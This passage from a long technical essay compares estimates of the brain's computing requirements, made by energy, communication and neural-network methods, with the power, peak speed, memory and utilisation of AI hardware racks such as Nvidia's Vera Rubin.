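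A network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate cells needs about 10^8 FLOP/s if it is used for a single cell, or 10^14 for the retina. Scaling both results up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for figures above his main range of 10^13 to 10^17. Nobody has shown that networks this large are necessary, and their size partly reflects their designers' choices. He is also surprised that the functions Moravec left out would multiply the computation by 10,000 to 100,000. The salamander network takes in black-and-white images measuring 50 by 50 pixels. With a similar number of operations per second, an image classifier can take in larger colour images and name what is in them.

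### Image classification, speech and translation

He has in mind EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. The correct label is among its top five predictions about 95% of the time, which is roughly as good as a person. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

To get from there to a brain estimate, Carlsmith needs to know what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes on this kind of recognition, and how much larger the classifier would have to be to match people fully. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. His middle case assumes that recognition takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's, and that the classifier has to be 100 times larger. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. If recognition takes 10% of the visual cortex and the classifier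 needs to be only ten times larger, the estimate falls to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. His high case assumes that recognition takes 1% of V1, which handles the early stages of vision, and that the classifier has to be 1,000 times larger, which gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Comparing image classifiers with the visual cortex has some justification. Classifiers develop detectors for edges and curves much like those in the cortex, and Cadena and colleagues (2019) used one to predict about half of the explainable variation in the firing of monkey V1 neurons. But they recorded from 307 neurons, and the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In mice, V1 activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. Classifiers don't represent either of these, and they perform worse than people on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

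Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up both numbers. He isn't sure that the share has a true value, and compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The answer also depends on the visual task chosen. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in a picture, needs 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2. To get well above 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, you have to assume that the classifier uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to cover 1% of V1. Carlsmith takes this as a weak sign that his main range isn't much too low.

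Eric Drexler made similar comparisons for speech and language in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Baidu's Deep Speech 2 transcribed speech about as accurately as people did, using about 10^9 FLOP/s. If transcription takes at least 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain is equivalent to no more than 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence every second. If translation takes 1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain is equivalent to 10^13 FLOP/s. AI Impacts quotes Drexler's conclusion that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity". That figure is an upper bound, at least a hundred times higher than these two results.

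Both calculations assume that the rest of the brain needs no more computing for its size than the parts that handle speech and translation. They also assume that the program does everything those parts do. Someone listening to a sentence usually understands it and could also write it down, so the program may be replacing a much smaller share of the brain than Drexler assumed. If transcription corresponds to 0.001% of the brain, his estimate rises from 10^12 to 10^14.

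### How much computation 20 watts could support

The energy method starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's 1961 principle that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. It requires no assumption about what any part of the brain does.

Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. A system's entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of states it could be in, so the erasure lowers the computer's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. If the surroundings are at absolute temperature T, the computer must therefore give them at least kT ln 2 of heat.

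The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin, and Boltzmann's constant, k, is 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The product of these and ln 2 (0.693) is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives the value as 2.968 × 10^-21. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this figure gives a maximum of about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

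The correct limit for 20 watts is 7 × 10^21. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a limit more than twice as high, 1.6 × 10^22, because it puts the minimum energy at only 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Using the base-10 logarithm of 2, which is 0.301, instead of the natural logarithm produces this lower energy figure and is probably where it came from.

The true limit should be lower, because by loose estimates the brain spends 40% of its 20 watts on tasks other than signalling, such as making proteins. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons* counts only the 3.66 watts available for spikes in the cortex and estimates 1.2 × 10^21 elementary operations per second. These corrections are small compared with the next step, converting erasures to FLOP.

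### From erased bits to FLOP

An ordinary 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and produces one. Unless the machine saves one of the inputs, it loses at least 8 bits, so 7 × 10^21 erasures per second would allow at most about 9 × 10^20 operations per second. Intermediate steps lose more bits. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses between N bits, for an ideal design, and N log N bits, which it considers more realistic. With a base-2 logarithm, the higher figure is 24 bits for an 8-bit operation, which lowers the limit to about 3 × 10^20 operations per second. Existing digital multiplier designs erase about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19.

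These are limits on a computer that does ordinary arithmetic on the brain's energy budget. They don't show how much arithmetic it takes to imitate the brain, because a physical system can do useful computation without erasing much information. For example, each product of two primes comes from only one pair, so recovering the primes needn't erase any information in principle, yet a computer may need an enormous number of FLOP to do it. In theory, any computation can use only reversible steps, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs.

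To turn the limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s, you have to assume that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to imitate it. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both seemed to expect this to be true. Riedel pointed out that the brain has to discard a lot of information to get from trillions of photons to a decision about which way to dodge a rock. But Paul Christiano noted that brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had access to them. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thinks some brain processes might be nearly reversible.

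Carlsmith finds arguments based on the energy use of the brain's known mechanisms more persuasive. A typical spike in the cortex dissipates 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Breaking down one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 25 kT, and the brain has enough energy to break down at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second. If the equivalent of a FLOP takes at least one molecule, the brain can't need more than roughly 10^20 FLOP/s. Christiano was very confident that it takes at least ten, which would cut the limit to 2 × 10^19. But some biological processes are far more efficient than spikes. Kempes and colleagues (2017) found, for example, that cells build proteins using only about ten times the Landauer minimum.

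As Carlsmith acknowledges, this argument hardly depends on Landauer's principle. It rests instead on the claim that the brain's machinery is too wasteful to do more than one FLOP's worth of useful work per kT ln 2 of energy. If that is true, kT ln 2 has no special significance, and the real limit on the brain's computing is probably much lower. For computers, too, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on this scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

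Even a loose limit helps judge the most detailed neuron models. A limit of 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, divided among 10^11 neurons, is 7 × 10^10 per neuron. Beniaguev's seven-layer network needs 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, which fits if each FLOP erases one bit but not if it erases eight. The biophysical simulation that the network imitates needs about 10^13, more than a hundred times the limit. A neuron can't be doing that much ordinary arithmetic, even if a computer has to do it to simulate one. Sandberg and Bostrom's higher levels of detail, at 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, also exceed the limit for the whole brain.

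### Comparing communication

Sending signals uses a large part of the brain's energy and space, and moving data is often what slows down large computers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers using traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In this benchmark, a computer searches a large random network of nodes joined by links, or edges, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. A brain can't run the benchmark, so the paper estimates its score by treating neurons as nodes, synapses as links, and each spike through a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain's score is 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

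This leaves out communication inside neurons. It also assumes that a spike carries about as much information as following a link in the benchmark does. One member of AI Impacts expected that assumption to be right to within a factor of two.

To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether the ratio applies to brains, and it varies even among computers. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku scored 204,068 billion TEPS on a Graph500 list, which ranks supercomputers by TEPS. Its arithmetic speed is 442 × 10^15 FLOP/s according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks them by FLOP/s. Fugaku's ratio is therefore about 0.46 billion TEPS per 10^12 FLOP/s, which would raise the brain estimate to between 4 × 10^16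 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

The converted figure isn't very independent of estimates based on computation, although AI Impacts describes its approach as relatively independent of them. The conversion starts from the same count of spikes through synapses that Carlsmith uses and multiplies it by about 530 FLOP per spike, where he allows 1 to 100.

The TEPS figure is more informative without the conversion, as a minimum for any computer that simulates every spike between neurons. In November 2014 the record was 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range. Fugaku later reached about 2 × 10^14 with 152,064 nodes (separate computers). The chip-maker NVIDIA then took first place on the 31st Graph500 list, reporting 4.1 × 10^14 from 8,192 of its H100 graphics chips in just over 1,000 nodes. That is 23 times the low estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of the high one. Later lists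 may include faster systems.

The network in NVIDIA's run had 35 trillion links, while the brain has five to nine times as many synapses. The brain's network is also much denser, averaging 3,600 to 6,400 incoming and outgoing connections per neuron, compared with 32 per node in the benchmark. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, and the benchmark's random links may be harder to follow than the brain's more local ones.

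The brain is still far ahead of computers in communication per watt. At 20 watts, it scores an estimated 9 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^13 TEPS per watt. The best machine on the small-data list in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) reached 2.2 × 10^10, so the brain is 40 to 1,400 times more efficient. That machine was also searching a network of only about 67 million nodes, less than a thousandth of the number of neurons in the brain.

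Christiano suggested comparing how fast the brain and a V100 graphics chip move data. Assuming about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that the brain moves 10^9 bytes per second over long distances and 10^11 between nearby neurons. The V100 can move 3 × 10^11 bytes per second to and from other chips, and 10^12 to and from its own memory. If evolution optimised the brain about as well for computation as for communication, the brain should compute no faster than the V100, so at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

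Comparing memory instead gives a very different result. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synaptic weights would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. By the same reasoning, the brain's computing power would equal that of all those chips combined, or 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith hasn't checked Christiano's figures and gives this method little weight.

### The estimates together

The table includes the estimates from the previous section. The racks are those of the invented example, each with 4 × 10^15 usable FLOP/s.

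| Method | FLOP/s for the brain | Racks in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes and firing decisions | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1/400 to 25 | May leave out details that matter |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's detailed models | 10^18 to 10^25 | 250 to 2.5 billion | May include details that don't matter |
| Moravec's retina estimate, with all scaling factors | 10^12 to 10^15 | 1/4,000 to 1/4 | Covers only some of what the retina does |
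| Neural networks that predict retinal spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | 2.5 to 25,000 | Networks may be larger than necessary |
| Image classifier and visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | 1/400 to 75 | Guesses the share of cortex and the size of classifier |
| Drexler's speech and translation comparisons | Under 10^15 | Under 1/4 | Guesses the share of the brain |
| Energy, one FLOP per erased bit | At most 7 × 10^21 | 1.75 million | Brain may compute without erasing many bits |
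| Energy, 8-bit operations | At most 9 × 10^20 | 225,000 | Brain's operations may not resemble FLOP |
| Energy, one ATP molecule per FLOP | At most 10^20 | 25,000 | Brain may have more efficient mechanisms |
| TEPS, converted to FLOP/s | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 2.5 to 75 | Ratio comes from a few supercomputers |
| Communication compared with a V100 | At most 10^14 | 1/40 | Ignores memory |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. In the example, these figures correspond to a quarter of a rack and 250,000 racks, respectively. His probabilities allow a substantial chance that the requirement lies between the two, so the brain could require far more than a quarter of a rack to match.

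He relies partly on the judgement of experts he interviewed, but he didn't try to interview a representative sample. He interviewed those who were willing to talk to him, some of whom other experts had recommended, and he thinks this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. His own training is in philosophy, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He lists a more standardised survey of expert opinion as further work.

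## The power and peak speed of one rack

The invented rack draws 10 kilowatts, about typical of an ordinary rack, and has a peak of 10^16 FLOP/s. The newest AI racks draw around twenty times as much power, and their peak is more than a hundred times higher. Makers publish several peak speeds for the same machine. For the rack that Nvidia started shipping in 2026, the highest is 1,500 times the lowest, so using the wrong one could easily invalidate a comparison with the brain.

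### Where the power goes

Nvidia's new rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, list its main parts as 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), 36 CPUs and 36 switch chips. The GPUs do most of the arithmetic, the CPUs are general-purpose processors that organise the work, and the switches let every GPU exchange data with every other. Each GPU can draw up to 2,300 watts, so all 72 can draw up to 166 kilowatts. Fast memory sits in the same package as each GPU. The CPUs, their memory, the switches and the network cards draw most of the rest of the rack's power.

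The building supplies alternating current at high voltage, but chips need direct current at about one volt. According to valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, power shelves inside the rack first convert the supply to direct current at 50 volts, and each shelf can handle 110 kilowatts. Converters near the chips then lower the voltage further. Each conversion turns some of the energy into heat inside the cabinet, so rack power includes these losses.

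Nearly all the electricity a rack uses ends up as heat, which limits how much equipment designers can fit into one cabinet. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. If the air can warm by 15 degrees, removing 10 kilowatts takes about 0.55 cubic metres of air per second, which fans can easily supply. Removing 230 kilowatts takes nearly 13 cubic metres per second, which would have to pass through a cabinet front of 1.2 square metres at about 38 kilometres per hour. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so less than 4 litres per second would be enough.

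In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates pressed against the chips. According to MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), Rubin is beyond the limit of air cooling and needs liquid cooling throughout. Nvidia allows coolant temperatures of up to 45 degrees Celsius, which is warm enough for large outdoor radiators to cool the liquid without evaporating any water. This can reduce the water and electricity the building uses for cooling.

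### Ordinary racks and AI racks

Most racks draw much less power than this. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators what rack power was most common at their site. The average answer was just over 11 kilowatts, up from 9 a year earlier. A few sites with very dense racks raise that average, which is 7.8 kilowatts without them. The most frequent answer was 4 to 5 kilowatts, which has been the usual range for more than a decade.

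Rack power varies widely. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), which uses the same survey, 69% of operators said their typical rack draws less than 10 kilowatts, and only 3% said it draws 50 or more. But 13% have at least one rack that draws 50 kilowatts or more.

Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* reports much higher averages from another survey, by the data-centre association AFCOM, of 16 kilowatts in 2025 and 27 in 2026. Uptime averages each site's most common rack, so a few AI racks in an otherwise ordinary building have little effect on its figure. The two surveys' respondents probably also differ. For an ordinary rack, 5 to 10 kilowatts seems fair. At 7.8 kilowatts each, nearly 30 ordinary racks draw as much power as one Vera Rubin rack running at 230 kilowatts.

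AI racks reached that level in a few years. A rack of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, draws 40 kilowatts, and one of the later Blackwell generation draws about 120, according to the Russian news article *Только одна стойка ускорителей Nvidia Kyber Ultra NVL576 будет потреблять 600 кВт* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* gives the same figure for Blackwell, while valley.town gives 120 to 140 kilowatts for Blackwell's GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 racks.

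Many articles put the power of a Vera Rubin rack at 190 kilowatts in an efficient setting called Max-Q and 230 kilowatts in a faster one called Max-P. Spheron, a cloud-computing company, points out that Nvidia hasn't published a rack power and that both numbers come from one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. The articles are therefore not independent evidence for these figures.

Supermicro, which builds these racks, provides better evidence. Its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* specifies liquid cooling with a capacity of 227 kilowatts per rack. Since the heat a rack gives off equals the electricity it draws, the company presumably expects a maximum power draw close to that.

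Chu and colleagues report that Max-P raises the draw of the whole rack by 20%, which would take it from 190 kilowatts to 228. Estimates based on the chips' power ratings are similar. Chu and colleagues give 1,800 watts per GPU for Max-Q and 2,300 for Max-P. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the servers in the GB200 rack draw 1.53 watts in total for every watt that goes to the GPUs. If the same ratio holds for Vera Rubin, the rack draws 198 kilowatts in Max-Q and 253 in Max-P. A range of 190 to 230 kilowatts is therefore reasonable, though the top could be a little low.

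This uncertainty hardly affects the number of racks, because Nvidia does publish the rack's peak speed.

### Successive AI racks

The table gives peak speeds in units of 10^15 FLOP/s and efficiency in units of 10^12 FLOP/s per watt of rack power. Memory means the fast memory in the GPU packages.

| Rack | Power (kW) | FP4 | FP8 | FP16 | Memory (TB) | FP8 per watt | FP16 per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
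| H100 rack with 32 GPUs | 40 | none | 63 | 32 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 120 | 720 | 360 | 180 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 120–140 | 1,080 | 360 | 180 | 20.7 | 2.6–3.0 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 190–230 | 2,520 | 1,260 | 288 | 20.7 | 5.5–6.6 | 1.3–1.5 |
| AMD Helios | – | 2,900 | 1,400 | – | 31 | – | – |
| Kyber, as announced in 2025 | 600 | 15,000 (inference) | 5,000 | – | 144 | 8.3 | – |

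The H100 row assumes four servers of eight GPUs each, about as many as 40 kilowatts can run. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at FP16 and twice that at FP8. The Blackwell speeds are derived from Chu and colleagues' comparisons with Rubin and from Nvidia's claims about how much later racks outperform the GB300. The Vera Rubin speeds are Nvidia's own figures.

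Nvidia often advertises a larger figure for "fast memory", which also includes the memory attached to the CPUs. For Vera Rubin, the total is 75 terabytes instead of 20.7. How much of a brain model would fit in memory is a separate question from speed.

From the GB200 to Vera Rubin, operations per watt roughly doubled at FP8 but hardly changed at FP16. Nvidia doubled the width of the GPU's matrix units, which multiply whole grids of numbers at once, only for FP4 and FP8. Chu and colleagues attribute this to Nvidia's belief that most AI work will move to those formats. So much of the recent gain in efficiency is available only to programs that can use low-precision numbers.

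AMD's Helios rack also has 72 GPUs. AMD gives its peak speed as 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s at FP4 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at FP8. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* lists 40.26 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU at FP4, which matches the rack figure when multiplied by 72. According to Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale*, AMD says the rack is in production and deployments will begin in the second half of 2026. Comparing its efficiency with Nvidia's would require a reliable figure for its power.

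### The planned Kyber rack

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced a 600-kilowatt rack called Kyber in March 2025. Data Center Dynamics reported its planned speed as 15 × 10^18 FLOP/s for FP4 inference and 5 × 10^18 for FP8 training, with the first racks due in the second half of 2027. Each GPU package was to contain four large dies (pieces of silicon) and a terabyte of memory.

Nvidia has since changed its plan. It first called the rack NVL576 because its 144 packages would contain 576 dies. By March 2026 it was calling the single rack NVL144, and NVL576 had come to mean eight smaller racks joined together (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia*). Specifications for an "NVL576" may therefore describe either system, depending on their date.

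Nvidia didn't give a new power figure when it showed the redesigned rack. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputer hardware, thought it had lost half its GPU density and wondered whether it now drew 300 kilowatts. But by his own counts, both versions hold 144 packages. The 2025 prototype had 72 trays with two packages each, and the 2026 version has 36 trays with four.

A later report makes 300 kilowatts more plausible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), Nvidia has replaced the four-die package with a two-die one because of manufacturing concerns, which halves the computing power of each package. The article also cites the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, which claims that Kyber won't ship until 2028 because of problems with the large circuit board that links its GPUs to its switches. Nvidia replied only, "Our roadmap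 is intact." In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reported that Nvidia was testing versions of the GPU with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory.

The Kyber row may therefore describe a machine that nobody will build. With half the silicon in each package, the rack would probably have about half the speed and draw about half the power, so its efficiency would stay near 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt at FP8. A forecast that combines the speed from the 2025 announcement with the power of the newer design would overstate the efficiency by a factor of two.

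Kyber also makes it less clear what counts as "one rack". Nvidia plans to supply it with 800-volt direct current, and Lockwood expects every Kyber rack to have a separate cabinet of power equipment beside it. The model of this cabinet he saw on display had seven 110-kilowatt shelves, one more than the original 600-kilowatt design needs. If he is right, counting every cabinet would give twice the number of processor racks.

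### Skipped zeros

Nvidia's headline speed for Vera Rubin is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for "FP4 inference" (running a trained model), but it gives only 2.52 × 10^18 for "FP4 training". Both figures refer to the same kind of arithmetic. The inference figure is sparse, which means that it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, while the training figure is dense and counts only operations that the chip performs. So although Carlsmith's estimates concern running a system rather than training it, that is not a reason to prefer the inference figure.

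Earlier Nvidia chips could skip zeros only in a fixed pattern. If a programmer set two of every four weights in a network to zero, the chip skipped those two, and Nvidia doubled the chip's advertised speed on that basis. Chu and colleagues say programmers mostly ignored the feature because forcing half the weights to zero made models less accurate.

Rubin detects and skips zeros as the data pass through and doesn't alter any other values, so this shouldn't make a model less accurate. Its speed depends on how many zeros there are, ranging from 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU with none to a maximum of 50 × 10^15. Chu and colleagues expect wider use of this method because it is automatic, but they report that many engineers are sceptical and think it very possible that the higher figure is "purely marketing".

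The dense figure is the right one for a brain comparison because Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses already leaves out idle synapses. A rack speed that includes skipped zeros would count the same reduction in work twice. Rubin's method also wouldn't help much with a program that does process idle synapses. Skipping all of them would cut the work by a factor of a thousand or more, but Nvidia's inference figure is only 43% above its training figure.

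Mixing the two kinds of figure can also reverse a comparison between makers. On Nvidia's headline figure, Vera Rubin is 24% faster than AMD's Helios at FP4, but on dense figures Helios is 15% faster. The Helios figures are probably dense, because AMD had already dropped fixed-pattern sparsity for FP4 and FP8 in the chip before the one in Helios.

### One rack at six speeds

The number format makes a much larger difference than the skipped zeros. These are Nvidia's figures for a single Vera Rubin rack, with efficiency calculated at 230 kilowatts:

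| Figure | Peak FLOP/s | Share of headline | FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 inference, with skipped zeros | 3.6 × 10^18 | 100% | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| FP4 training, dense | 2.52 × 10^18 | 70% | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| FP8 | 1.26 × 10^18 | 35% | 5.5 × 10^12 |
| FP16 | 2.88 × 10^17 | 8% | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| FP32 | 9.36 × 10^15 | 0.26% | 4.1 × 10^10 |
| FP64 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 0.07% | 1.0 × 10^10 |

Speed drops steeply between FP16 and FP32 because the figures are for different hardware. The matrix units provide the speeds for FP16 and coarser formats, while the FP32 and FP64 figures are for more flexible units that handle shorter lists of numbers. Software can also imitate FP64 by combining many operations on coarser numbers. Lockwood lists 200 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU for this method, six times the 33 × 10^12 that the GPU reaches directly, but the method works only for matrix multiplication.

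The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed at FP64, so comparing them with a rack's headline figure can be misleading. At FP64, the entire Japanese supercomputer Fugaku is about 180 times as fast as one Vera Rubin rack, although the rack's headline figure makes it look eight times as fast as Fugaku.

The rack's FP8 speed, 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is the best one to compare with Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, because he guesses that 8 bits are enough. Someone who doubts that guess could use the FP16 speed instead, which is lower by a factor of 4.4.

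FP8 is probably unsuitable for the more detailed neuron models. A Hodgkin-Huxley simulation calculates the membrane voltage by adding thousands of very small changes, many of which would vanish when rounded to 8 bits. It also has to evaluate exponentials, which isn't matrix multiplication. The FP32 figure, which is 135 times lower, is a safer basis for comparison with these models. Detailed models therefore need more racks both because they require more operations and because the rack performs those operations more slowly.

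### The watts of the chip, the rack and the building

Efficiency figures also depend on which power use they count. Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier estimated in December 2025 that GPUs account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power use, a finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

For every 100 watts the GPUs draw, their servers draw 153, including the GPUs. Network switches and management computers outside the servers multiply this by 1.14, for a total of 174 watts. Cooling, lighting and conversion losses in the building multiply it by another 1.4, for a total of 244. The GPUs' 100 watts are 41% of that.

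The server ratio comes from the GB200 rack's specifications, and the ratio for other equipment comes from Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of these racks, so the ratios may differ for other hardware. Emberson and Cottier also assume that everything runs at full load. Their factor of 1.4 for the building is the average of two estimates for large or AI data centres, 1.35 and 1.44. Donnellan and colleagues found an average of 1.52 across data centres of all kinds, but that is an annual figure and includes many older buildings.

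At Vera Rubin's higher power setting, the GPUs draw about 166 kilowatts and the whole rack draws about 230. Epoch AI's two further multipliers bring the building's power per rack to about 367 kilowatts. Dividing the same FP8 peak by each of these gives 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt of GPU power, 5.5 × 10^12 per watt of rack power and 3.4 × 10^12 per watt of building power. Multiplying the GPU figure by the building's power would overstate the speed by a factor of 2.2.

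Supermicro's plans provide a rough check. They allow 5 megawatts for a 16-rack unit of 1,152 GPUs and its supporting equipment. That is about 312 kilowatts per rack, somewhat less than Epoch AI's multipliers give but well above the 227 kilowatts that each rack's cooling can remove.

Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 556 racks. This is harder to accept because it leaves only 180 kilowatts per rack, which is less than the rack itself draws even in the efficient setting and leaves nothing for cooling or other equipment. The figure probably relies on Nvidia's power-management software, MaxLPS, which moves power around the site as different machines need it. Nvidia claims the software lets operators produce the same output with up to 30% less power.

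A site run this way can have more GPUs than it could run at full power at the same time. Nvidia gives the site's dense FP4 speed as 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is the peak of one GPU multiplied by 40,000. Dividing by 100 megawatts gives 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s per watt for the whole site, slightly better than the 1.1 to 1.3 × 10^13 for a single rack, even though the rack's figure excludes power for cooling. The site probably couldn't sustain that speed, so dividing a large data centre's advertised FLOP/s by its megawatts can make the hardware look more efficient than it is.

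## Memory, data movement and simulations of whole brains

A rack reaches its peak speed only if its arithmetic units always have numbers to work on. A GPU keeps a network's weights in memory chips beside the processor and must fetch each one before using it. The brain avoids this step because a synapse both stores a weight and applies it to the signal.

Each Rubin GPU can read up to 22 terabytes per second from its fast memory, so the 72 in a Vera Rubin rack can read about 1.6 petabytes (1.6 × 10^15 bytes) per second. The rack's peak is 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP/s in FP8, a format that uses one byte per number. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the rack therefore has to do about 800 operations for every byte it reads.

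### Utilisation in AI and in brain models

Training can meet this requirement because the program applies each weight to thousands of words at once. Even so, Meta reported a utilisation of only 38% to 43% when training its largest model on up to 16,000 H100s (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Chips also lose time exchanging results and waiting for each other.

Utilisation varies much more when people use the finished model. The model reads a prompt in one go, so each weight again serves many words. Google researchers reported 76% utilisation for this step in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022). But the model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, using every weight for one multiplication and one addition each time. With a single user, a Vera Rubin rack would do two operations per byte instead of 800, so its utilisation would be about 0.25%. Serving 100 users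 at once could raise this to 25%, though the rack also has to store and read each user's conversation.

A brain model that adds one weight for each arriving spike does only one operation per byte. This limits the Vera Rubin rack to at most about 0.13% utilisation, or 1.6 × 10^15 usable FLOP/s. That is less than the invented rack's 4 × 10^15, even though the Vera Rubin rack has 126 times the peak speed. Running many copies of the same brain wouldn't help much, because at one spike per second, two copies would rarely need the same synapse in the same millisecond and so could seldom share a fetched weight.

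### Racks needed to hold the synapses

At one byte each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, so storing this data takes about 5 to 48 racks. A single rack's peak FP8 speed, however, is more than ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

One byte is enough for a weight, but a simulator also has to store which neuron the synapse leads to. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so a weight and a full address need about six bytes. That raises the count to between 29 and 290 racks.

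Real simulators use even more memory. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU, which allows about 25 bytes per synapse. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe a simulation with 100 trillion synapses that needs at least 4,608 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Those nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory in total, or about 26 bytes per synapse. Both figures per synapse are upper limits, because some of the memory holds neurons and message buffers and some may be unused. At 25 bytes per synapse, a brain would fill 120 to 1,200 Vera Rubin racks.

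Using Bartol's estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse instead of one byte would cut the count to between 3 and 28 racks. A rack has 75 terabytes of memory, including the memory attached to its CPUs. Using all of it would cut the one-byte count to between 2 and 13 racks, but the GPUs would have to fetch some of the weights over slower links.

Feng and colleagues save memory by not storing synapses. Their program generates each neuron's random connections from a seed, then regenerates them from the same seed whenever the neuron fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on 0.78% of the brain's regions. The method works because the model's synapses are random and never change. A real brain's synaptic weights depend on what it has learned, and no short seed could regenerate them, so a model that has to retain what it learns can't use this method.

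A system that only has to match the brain's performance might need to store far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses. So the memory count, like the more detailed operation counts, applies most directly to brain-like models.

### Racks needed to read them in time

A program that reads every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, reads 10^17 to 10^18 bytes per second at one byte per synapse. That takes the bandwidth of about 63 to 630 racks. If the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives, and each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, it reads 10^13 to 10^15 bytes per second, which takes less than one rack.

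| Task | Racks for 10^14 synapses | Racks for 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Store 4.7 bits per synapse | 3 | 28 |
| Store one byte per synapse | 5 | 48 |
| Store a weight and a full address (6 bytes) | 29 | 290 |
| Store 25 bytes per synapse | 120 | 1,200 |
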